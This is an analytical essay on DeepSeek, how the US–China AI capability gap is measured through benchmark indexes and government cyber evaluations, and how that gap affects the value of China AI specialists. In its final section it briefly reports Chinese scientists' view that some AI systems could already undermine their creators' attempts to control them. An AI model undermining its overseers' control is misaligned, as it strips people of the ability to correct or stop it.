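# How DeepSeek and Chinese Frontier Progress Changed the Value of China AI Expertise

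## What China AI expertise is, and what was believed before DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. A Chinese hedge fund had set up the company less than two years earlier. In mathematics and competitive programming, R1 scored about as well as o1, the reasoning model that the American company OpenAI had announced in September 2024, and DeepSeek let anyone download R1. Investors were alarmed, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost a record $600 billion of market value in one day, according to TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim*.

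The release also raised a question about the analysts, researchers and officials who specialize in Chinese AI. If a Chinese company could come this close to the best American models, was their knowledge worth more than before, and to whom? The answer may differ for interest, jobs and influence. Interest in China can jump within a week, as it did that January. Funding for jobs that require knowledge of China comes more slowly, if at all, and the people who fill them may still have no effect on what a government or a company decides.

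China AI expertise is knowledge of Chinese AI developers, research, policy, chips or institutions that lets a person answer questions a general AI analyst cannot. A China specialist is someone of any nationality whose employer pays them mainly for that knowledge.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability available at the time. New releases raise that standard, so a model can fall behind the frontier without changing. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the best Chinese and the best American models. Analysts usually express it as the number of months since an American developer released a model as capable as the best Chinese one.

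A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Most leading American companies keep these private and let customers use the model only through a paid service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with enough hardware can run, test or alter the model. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, from the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, explains that developers usually withhold the training code and data, so outsiders can build on the model but cannot recreate it or check what went into it.

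Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, stronger one. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes using about 800,000 examples to pass R1's reasoning on to six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. DeepSeek has also been accused of distilling other companies' models. In *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) thought that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models, whose terms of service forbid such use. DeepSeek says that its base model learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, and that it added none on purpose. Someone with only the model's weights cannot check whether this is true.

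Export controls are US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The first controls on advanced AI chips came in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for Chinese customers. One, the H800, computes as fast as the H100 sold elsewhere but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. A later one, the H20, could be sold to China until the Trump administration imposed a licence requirement in April 2025. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of China's industrial policy for AI, dates the restrictions on chipmaking equipment to 2018 and credits them with delaying the mass production of Chinese AI chips by years.

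### Four kinds of expertise

One kind of China AI expertise is the ability to read Chinese policy and politics. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's second-highest decision-making body, held a study session on AI at which Xi Jinping called for a system of hardware and software that is *zizhu kekong*. MERICS translates the phrase as "independent and controllable", RAND as "autonomously controllable". An official in London or Washington can read either translation, but needs a specialist to say whether the phrase marks a change and whether the state is funding it. MERICS finds that the stress on self-reliance is fairly recent, since earlier documents still called for international cooperation. It also finds that the state gives its heaviest support to chips and much less direct help to model developers. RAND adds that officials in Beijing talk less than their American counterparts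 about a race to artificial general intelligence and more about uses in industry.

A second kind is technical judgement of Chinese models and papers, such as checking whether DeepSeek's published training figures are consistent. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, by the research group Epoch AI, does this. It first separates pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, from the reinforcement learning that came afterwards, because public discussion kept confusing the two. It then multiplies 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text) by the 180,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for each trillion. The result is about 2.66 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million at $2 an hour, which agrees with DeepSeek's own figure. This work requires knowledge of machine learning far more than knowledge of China. DeepSeek wrote its papers in English, so a competent engineer with no experience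 of China can check the calculations.

Tracing chips, firms and money is a different skill. Patel and colleagues, working from outside the company, tried to estimate the hardware behind DeepSeek's modest figures. They believed that DeepSeek and its parent fund, High-Flyer, had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, with a further $944 million to operate them. To make such estimates, an analyst has to know which chips American rules allowed in which year and how Chinese buyers get round those rules. RAND lists stockpiling, smuggling and the use of data centres abroad, from Mexico to Malaysia, among their methods. The same skill applies to chipmaking inside China. According to MERICS, Huawei has access to as much as 70 percent of the capacity of SMIC, the country's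 most advanced maker of logic chips.

The last kind is working relationships with Chinese researchers and officials. If a Western institute can't find out from documents whether a Chinese developer tests its models for dangerous abilities before release, a specialist who has known someone at the company for years can ask, or can bring the right people to a track-two dialogue (unofficial talks between experts from two countries). On 26 January 2025, soon after R1's release, Guangmi Li, who founded the Chinese firm Shixiang, gathered dozens of researchers, investors and practitioners for a closed-door discussion of DeepSeek. Their published notes, which the newsletter ChinaTalk translated as *DeepSeek the view from China*, include a complaint about a "relative dearth of high-quality information" about the company, so even people in the Chinese industry were short of facts. Anyone who read Chinese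 could get the notes from WeChat, but only someone who knew a participant could ask what they left out. Such relationships leave little public trace, which makes their value harder to assess than that of a translation or a chip estimate.

### The American lead as people saw it before 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, soon after the first controls on advanced chips. Some experts at the time put the American lead at three years or more, according to Chow (2026) in the *South China Morning Post* article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* This is thin evidence of what people believed, because Chow does not name the experts and was looking back from July 2026, when the contrast with the present made the article more striking. MERICS supports the milder claim that China lagged in the first years after ChatGPT and became a contributor to the cutting edge with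 DeepSeek's models of late 2024.

The belief was reasonable enough given what most people could see. Washington had cut Chinese companies off from the best chips and from the machines needed to make their own. Several well-known Chinese models, including those of Baichuan and 01.AI, used the architecture of Meta's Llama, which fitted the view that China was a follower. Chinese investors were not rushing to fund AI either. Patel and colleagues report that when High-Flyer founded DeepSeek in May 2023, it funded the company itself because outside investors saw no business model and had little interest.

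Not everyone was surprised in January 2025. Patel and colleagues had been writing about DeepSeek for months, and they point out that one of its main technical advances, a way of cutting the memory a model needs while it answers, had appeared with an earlier model in May 2024. Analysts at S&P Global also rejected the idea of a sudden shift in leadership, because Chinese start-ups had already made large strides. These accounts are weak evidence that specialists in general saw DeepSeek coming and were ignored. People who had followed the company had every reason to say so afterwards, and nobody has counted those who watched China closely but missed it, since they had good reason to keep quiet.

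The effect of a three-year American lead on demand for specialists has to be inferred, since employers do not announce the questions they see no need to ask. China mattered as a future rival, because Beijing had published a national AI strategy in 2017 and aimed to lead the world by 2030. It also mattered as a market, where Nvidia sold more than a million H20 chips in 2024 alone, and as a regulator, whose bans kept out the leading Western chatbots and Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models. This created work for people who could read policy or trace chips, but much less for people who could judge a Chinese model. Anyone who wanted to know what the most capable systems could do, or what dangers they might bring, would learn it from American laboratories years before a Chinese model of the same strength arrived.

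China expertise still had value to people who believed in a long lead. They relied on export controls to preserve that lead, which if anything made the work of chip specialists more important. But the belief removed the reason to look to Chinese developers for news about the frontier.

### V3, R1 and the six-million-dollar figure

On 26 December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, the model on which it built R1. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which saves computation. To turn V3's base version into a reasoning model, DeepSeek gave it questions with checkable answers, had it write 16 attempts at each, and rewarded attempts that were correct and in the right format. Each attempt's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training made the above-average attempts more likely. This stage of training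 used no human examples of reasoning, yet the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students. Because R1-Zero also wrote badly and mixed Chinese with English, DeepSeek added worked examples and a second round of reinforcement learning to produce R1.

R1 scored 79.8 percent on that competition, against 79.2 for o1. It was behind o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5 against 75.7) and far behind on a test of factual recall (30.1 against 47.0). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because researchers in mainland China had trouble accessing the model. Patel and colleagues also note that OpenAI had by then shown results for o3, a much stronger successor. R1 had caught up with a model already on sale, but not with the best models American laboratories had built.

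DeepSeek's cost claim caused most of the commotion. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the figures for V3, and the later version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives those for R1. Both sets of figures are based on a rental price of $2 an hour for an H800 GPU.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
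| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| V3: total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| R1: creation of training examples | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| R1: total | 147,000 | $0.294 million |

The "$6 million" figure is thus for V3, though many reports attached it to R1. DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 when it released the model. Patel and colleagues suspected in January that DeepSeek left the number out to hide how many chips it owned. heise online's *Deepseek-R1* traces the $294,000 figure to *Nature*'s peer review later that year. The later figures are at least consistent with one another. Running 512 chips for 198 hours and then for 80 comes to about 142,000 chip-hours, and the training examples account for the rest.

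Both totals cover only the runs that produced the finished models. The V3 report says that the sum excludes earlier research and trial experiments. It also leaves out salaries and hardware purchases. Patel and colleagues compared the popular reading to mistaking the price of one item on a parts list for the price of the whole product, and Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* gave a similar warning. Still, DeepSeek's efficiency looks real when its training runs are compared with similar runs for other models. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a smaller model, took about 30.8 million chip-hours, eleven times as many as V3.

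Commentators drew opposite policy lessons from the same releases. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to economise. Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, granted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had come close to American models in some respects, but concluded that the controls mattered more than ever. The cost table doesn't show which view is right. It would help to know how many chips DeepSeek had and when it bought them; High-Flyer had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s in 2021, before any restrictions. Working out what DeepSeek had takes expertise in tracing chips, whereas correcting the six-million-dollar story took only a careful reading of a few pages of English.

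DeepSeek's openness changed who could do the technical part. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed *Nature* version of the paper, also made samples of the data public. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* notes that few AI companies submit a leading model to peer review. Government testers abroad, and any engineer with enough hardware, could now run R1 on their own machines. They didn't need to ask DeepSeek, know Chinese or have a contact at the company. The download did not include the full training data, the record of chip purchases, or anything about DeepSeek's dealings with the Chinese state.

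## How far behind Chinese models are, and how the gap is measured

DeepSeek was about four months behind when judged by the mathematics competition on which R1 matched o1, but it had not caught up when judged by factual recall. Estimates of the capability gap vary so much from test to test that analysts who want one figure combine many tests first.

### From scores to months

To measure how far behind a Chinese model is, an analyst places every model on one scale of ability, then looks up when an American developer first released a model at the Chinese model's level. Epoch AI publishes the data needed for this. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, on a scale that gives OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. The first American model to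 reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore about five months behind.

Dividing the score gap by the frontier's rate of progress gives a second estimate of the lag from the same data. When Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7, about 6 points higher. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 6 points equal a little over five months.

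The close agreement is partly luck. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6 a range of 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5, which came out more than eight months before Kimi, scores above the lower end, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days after Kimi, scores just above the upper end. Taken alone, the range would allow any lag from zero to more than eight months. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because Epoch's ranges for American models also extend further above the score than below it, which suggests that much of the error is common to all the models.

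Averaging raw scores would not produce a usable scale. Developers and testers run different models on different benchmarks, and ten points on an easy test mean less than ten on a hard one. Item response theory, a technique from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that tests AI models, uses the simplest version:

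p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and e is a constant, about 2.718. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance rises to 73 percent. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the full set of results across models and tasks. The fit accounts for task difficulty, so it doesn't penalize a model that has taken only hard tests.

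The drawback is that each model gets a single number for ability. A model that is very good at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a score somewhere in between, which depends on which tasks the tester chose and how much weight each kind carries.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight months

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. CAISI (2026) reported the model's results on nine benchmarks in five areas, alongside those of three American models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Every row except the last shows the percentage of tasks solved.

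| Area | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32 | 46 | 71 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified (faults in real programs) | 74 | 79 | 81 | 73 |
| Software | PortBench (rewriting tools in another programming language) | 44 | 60 | 78 | 41 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 | 87 |
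| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46 | 63 | 79 | – |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 | 90 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 99 | 92 |
| All | Fitted ability, in points | 800 | 999 | 1,260 | 749 |

On CAISI's points scale, a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, which multiplies its odds by about 14, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. The eight-month lag comes from CAISI's finding that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

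DeepSeek chose different tests for its own report, and on those V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The table suggests why the gap was two months on DeepSeek's tests and eight on CAISI's. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and came within a point of it on GPQA-Diamond. It fell 14 to 17 points short on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI gives the five areas equal weight, so strong results in mathematics could not make up for weak ones in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning.

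The choice of tests affects the measured gap far more than statistical error does. DeepSeek's choice moved the estimate by six months. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro's ability is 28 points either way, which equals about two weeks of progress at the American frontier if GPT-5 was near 800 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 reached 1,260 the following April, a rise of roughly 54 points a month.

An outsider cannot repeat the whole evaluation. CAISI has not published PortBench, and only a few third parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks it used, yet much of V4 Pro's deficit came from these two benchmarks. CAISI has a good reason to use hidden tests, since a developer can't train a model on answers it has never seen. CAISI also says it chose its benchmarks before it had the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly. The hacking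 puzzles support CAISI's finding, because V4 Pro also did badly on them and CAISI describes that benchmark as public, though it estimated the score from a sample of the puzzles. Readers still can't use the table to check the match with GPT-5, because it has no GPT-5 column.

CAISI's cost comparison is weaker because it covers only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI left out the others because they did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. This is useful to a buyer choosing between two cheap models of similar ability, but of little use to one paying for a leading American model. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced AI, compared V4 Pro with such a model, Anthropic's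 Opus 4.5. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 a task at DeepSeek's advertised prices and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

In July, CAISI repeated the exercise with GLM-5.2, released on 16 June by Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which gives a lag of six months. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7, which was only two months old. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored far below even Opus 4.6. The July report gives a fuller account of the method, including how CAISI fits its trend lines, but PortBench remains unpublished.

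The estimated gap fell from eight months in April to six in June, but some of that drop may come from leaving out a test of abstract reasoning. V4 Pro had trailed Opus 4.6 by the most on ARC-AGI-2, and the results for GLM-5.2 don't include that test or any other test of abstract reasoning.

### Longer series and narrower tests

Epoch AI, which has followed the two countries for longer, finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Its data end in December 2025, so they cover R1 but not V4 Pro or GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's average is close to CAISI's results even though the two organisations use different indexes, and this agreement is better evidence for a lag of this size than either figure alone.

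UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the gap only in hacking ability. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and also had them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On a simulated network called The Last Ones, where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute therefore puts the gap at four to seven months. In its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

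CAISI also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to Opus 4.6's, so two governments' testers agree on that point. UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence than the short-task results because it comes from fewer tests. It also says its results probably understate the open-weight models' ability slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It warns that these results don't show whether open-weight developers will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026.

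### Open against closed, China against America

UK AISI's figure of four to seven months measures the gap between open-weight and closed models. People often quote such figures as the gap between China and the United States, an easy mistake in 2026 because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American.

But each country has both open and closed models. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, and Alibaba sells access to Qwen3-Max without publishing its weights. Epoch's scores for the end of 2025 put Qwen3-Max at 145.28 and Alibaba's best open-weight model at 145.26, so it made almost no difference then which one was used to represent China. If a Chinese company kept a much stronger model closed, that model would narrow the gap between China and the United States but not the gap between open and closed models.

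In May 2026, Epoch put the lag of open-weight models at four months, compared with the seven it gives for Chinese models. These figures don't conflict, because they cover different models and different periods. The first is an average since January 2026, and the second is an average since 2023. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that the open-weight lag had grown slightly, from three months in Epoch's October 2025 analysis. UK AISI's cyber tests showed it shrinking over much the same time. UK AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on outside data and gave four to eight months.

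### Kimi K3 and the claim of weeks

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Alibaba released a new model at about the same time. Within days, Chow wrote that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time". The article discloses that Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*.

GPQA-Diamond can no longer separate the leading models, because nearly all of them now score above 90 percent. Moonshot AI's own figures put its Kimi K3 roughly level with the top American models, at 93.5 percent against 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The same table puts GLM-5.2 ahead of Opus 4.8, 91.2 to 91.0, although CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall.

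The first independent results came on 23 July and covered only hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and has it build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the victim's machine, on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, a multi-step attack test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

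Kimi K3 was a clear advance on the previous month's best Chinese model but still far behind frontier US models in hacking. The institutes call their assessment preliminary, and they estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible reason for the shortfall. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a separate test of a copy that Irregular ran itself, found the model strong on self-contained technical tasks and especially good at turning partial access into a complete attack. These cyber tests rule out a US lead of only weeks in hacking, but determining whether the lead in general ability is that short would require a broad test like the one CAISI gave V4 Pro.

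Other claims of near-parity use percentages. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cited a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 percent in October, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. The Stanford and Bloomberg Intelligence figures can't both describe one shrinking gap, since Stanford's was below 3 percent before Bloomberg Intelligence's was 9 percent. The October figure compares scores on a benchmark called LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best score was 83.4. Converting that 2.3-point difference into months would require knowing how long American models took to gain those points. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench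 were Chinese.

Later that autumn, a different index gave the opposite impression. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which slightly lowered Chinese models' scores. The article also cites Epoch's estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5. It forecasts that the gap could reach nine months if tighter rules on renting chips abroad and stronger defences against distillation hold Chinese developers back.

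### Doubts from Chinese developers

Some people building Chinese models had doubted the catch-up well before this. At AGI-Next, a conference that Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026, Zhipu's founder Tang Jie said that the success of Chinese open-weight models might lead some to think China had overtaken the United States, but that "our gap might still be widening". His reason was that American companies keep most of their models closed. The quotation comes from ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), which translates about half of a Chinese transcript.

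The moderator later asked the panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, also known as Justin Lin, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said 20 percent and called even that very optimistic. He estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power, and said his own team used most of its computing power to serve existing customers. Yao Shunyu of Tencent, formerly of OpenAI, thought the probability quite high, provided China could solve its shortage of chipmaking machines and find more people willing to take risks.

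Two Western reports give a slightly more pessimistic version of Lin's answer than ChinaTalk's translation, which has him say 20 percent. *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, a CNN analysis by Liu, quotes him as saying "Below 20 percent", and The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* has "less than 20 percent". The difference is small, but settling it requires understanding the original Chinese. Caixin Global's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026), published two days after the conference, also reported that Chinese developers still trailed the best closed American models and risked falling further behind.

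Tang and Lin knew what their own laboratories could afford, so their remarks are informed judgements, but neither offered a measurement. Lin was also answering a question about which company would lead years later. Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong two days before Tang spoke, so Tang had a commercial reason to sound confident and did not. But a gap is also a good argument for more support. Tang suggested that the government could help give researchers more time for innovation, and the moderator closed the panel by calling for more capital and computing power.

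Tang could also have been right about a widening gap even if the lag in months was falling, because a shorter lag behind a faster-improving leader can mean a larger difference in ability. Epoch found that models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, while the frontier has improved by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. A follower seven months behind a leader improving at 6 points a year trails by 3.5 points. If the leader speeds up to 14 points a year, the follower trails by 4.7 points even if it cuts its lag to four months.

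### What the estimates support together

On broad measurements, the best released American models stayed ahead of Chinese ones from 2023 to late 2026, usually by four to eight months, which makes a lead of years or of only weeks unlikely. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, allowed for 3 to 12 months in a report that 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) carried in Chinese translation. Whether the gap is narrowing or widening is much less certain. Tests of hacking pointed to a narrower gap in mid-2026 and some of the autumn evidence to a wider one, but changes in the tests make both comparisons less reliable. All of these figures cover only models that outsiders could test, so they cannot show what either country's laboratories had yet to release.

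Chinese models can improve very fast and still lag by a steady amount, since a follower has to improve as quickly as the leader just to stay seven months behind. That may be one reason why people kept talking about China catching up after the evidence stopped supporting it. Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this perception also comes from fear of losing a race, more than from evaluation results, noting that evaluations had consistently put Chinese models behind for a year.

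Interpreting these estimates takes expertise. In its nine-month warning, Tom's Hardware cites Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models trail by three to six months, then treats this as the gap between East and West. Epoch reports a four-month lag for open-weight models and an average gap of 8 points, but at Epoch's own rate of 14 points a year, that gap would take nearly seven months to close. The two ways of converting scores to months can give different results because frontier progress comes in jumps, so a reader has to know which one produced the headline figure. As with DeepSeek's training costs, most of the expertise needed is technical. A China specialist is more likely than a technical expert to know which Chinese companies keep their best models closed, or what Tang and Lin actually said.

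## How a smaller gap changes the value of one more specialist

Suppose an American developer finds that its newest model can break into well-defended computer networks, and considers holding it back for six months so that banks and hospitals can fix their systems. If the best Chinese models are three years behind, the developer can wait and still be two and a half years ahead. If they are seven months behind, which is Epoch AI's average since 2023, waiting would leave it one month ahead. The banks and hospitals would also have less time, because a Chinese developer may soon publish the weights of an equally capable model, and nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded.

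With a three-year gap, the developer could decide without knowing much about China, but with a seven-month gap it would want to know which Chinese laboratories are working on the same ability, whether they would publish the result, and whether Beijing would let them. This is the best reason to expect a smaller gap to make China AI expertise more valuable, but it only shows that more decisions depend on what happens in China. One more specialist makes no difference to those decisions if nobody wants advice, if the advice is no better than a guess, or if a colleague would have said the same thing.

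### Estimating marginal value

Marginal value is the difference made by one more person doing a kind of work, given those who already do it. For a specialist who might advise on a particular decision, it is roughly the product of four numbers:

V = R × O × I × N

R, for relevance, is the chance that Chinese conduct matters to the decision. O, for openness, is the chance that such a decision is open to advice. I is how much good advice improves the outcome, as a share of the difference between the worst outcome and the best. N is the chance that nobody else would have given the same advice.

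All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Situation | R | O | I | N | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gap narrows | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.0008 |
| After, with more rivals in the field | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.0015 |
| After, with more rivals and less openness | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.00075 |

At the start, the specialist can expect to secure 0.08 percent of what is at stake. When the gap narrows, Chinese conduct matters three times as often, but the specialist's value less than doubles because other people have taken up the subject too. A drop in openness to advice from 0.10 to about 0.053 is enough to cancel that gain. If politics halves openness to 0.05, the specialist ends up worth slightly less than at the start.

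V is a share of the stakes, so a smaller gap could still raise the specialist's total value by making each decision more important. In the least favourable case above, the stakes would have to grow by about 7 percent to make up for the loss.

The example also assumes that Chinese conduct rarely mattered before January 2025, which may be wrong. Epoch AI's data show no lead of years even then, so many decisions may already have depended on China while the people making them believed the U.S. was years ahead. In that case, R was 0.6 all along, and O was very low because officials saw no reason to ask. If O was 0.03 (another invented number) and N was 0.8, V was about 0.0007 before DeepSeek. The rise to 0.0015 would then come from greater attention rather than a smaller gap, and it could vanish when attention moved elsewhere, even if Chinese models stayed just as close.

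The result also depends on the kind of expertise. N is low for technical judgement of open-weight models because so many engineers can supply it, and a run of strong Chinese models may create more work for general AI testers than for China specialists. N is high for someone with a friend inside a Chinese laboratory, but what the friend says may never reach a decision-maker.

Tests of Chinese models help establish R, since a model with no dangerous abilities changes few decisions. They can also show whether knowledge of China makes a test better, which is part of I. Questions from officials show only that they think China matters. A funded post in government, at an AI company or at a research organisation is better evidence of openness. A decision that changed because of a specialist's advice would be better still, since it would be evidence for both O and I. Counts of specialists and applicants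 are evidence for N. The argument over whether to compete or cooperate with China affects O, because it influences which advice a government will listen to, and I, because advice about an agreement is worth little if no agreement is possible.

### 80,000 Hours' advice before and after DeepSeek

80,000 Hours, a British charity that advises people on how to do good through their careers, published its review *China-related AI safety and governance paths* in 2022, more than two years before R1. Its archive lists an updated version under February 2026, 13 months after R1, and the current text is titled *China-related AI safety and governance*. If DeepSeek raised the value of China specialists in the charity's view, the differences between the two versions should reflect that.

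| Item | 2022 version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons in favour | Five | The same five |
| Objections | Four | The same four |
| Rating | Sometimes recommended | Sometimes recommended |
| Depth of research | Shallow investigation | Shallow investigation |
| People working on China–Western coordination | About 100, as of 2021 | About 100, as of 2021 |
| Chinese companies suggested | 4 | 9 |
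| Chinese academic laboratories suggested | 4 | 6 |
| Chinese policy institutes suggested | 7 | 8 |
| American and British think tanks suggested | 4 | 5 |

The five reasons fit the model fairly well. Two concern R, namely that managing advanced AI safely may require unprecedented international coordination and that China and the United States will not coordinate without deliberate effort. The growing interest in AI safety within China concerns O, and the small number of people in the field concerns N. The last reason, that China expertise is useful for many other purposes, is not part of the product because it concerns what specialists can do if their plans for AI fail.

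Only the passage on Chinese interest in safety has changed much. In 2022, 80,000 Hours relied on a survey of 49 Chinese AI researchers from early 2020, in which 71 percent called the level of concern about AI safety in China moderate and 6 percent called it significant. The current version replaces the survey with examples of what Chinese institutions have done. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peking University publish safety research on frontier systems. A 2025 government framework acknowledges that people could lose control of AI or use it to make weapons of mass destruction. At a dialogue in Shanghai the same year, leading Chinese scientists agreed that some AI systems could already undermine their creators' attempts to control them. This is better evidence than a small survey, though frameworks and joint statements show only that Chinese institutions are willing to discuss the risks.

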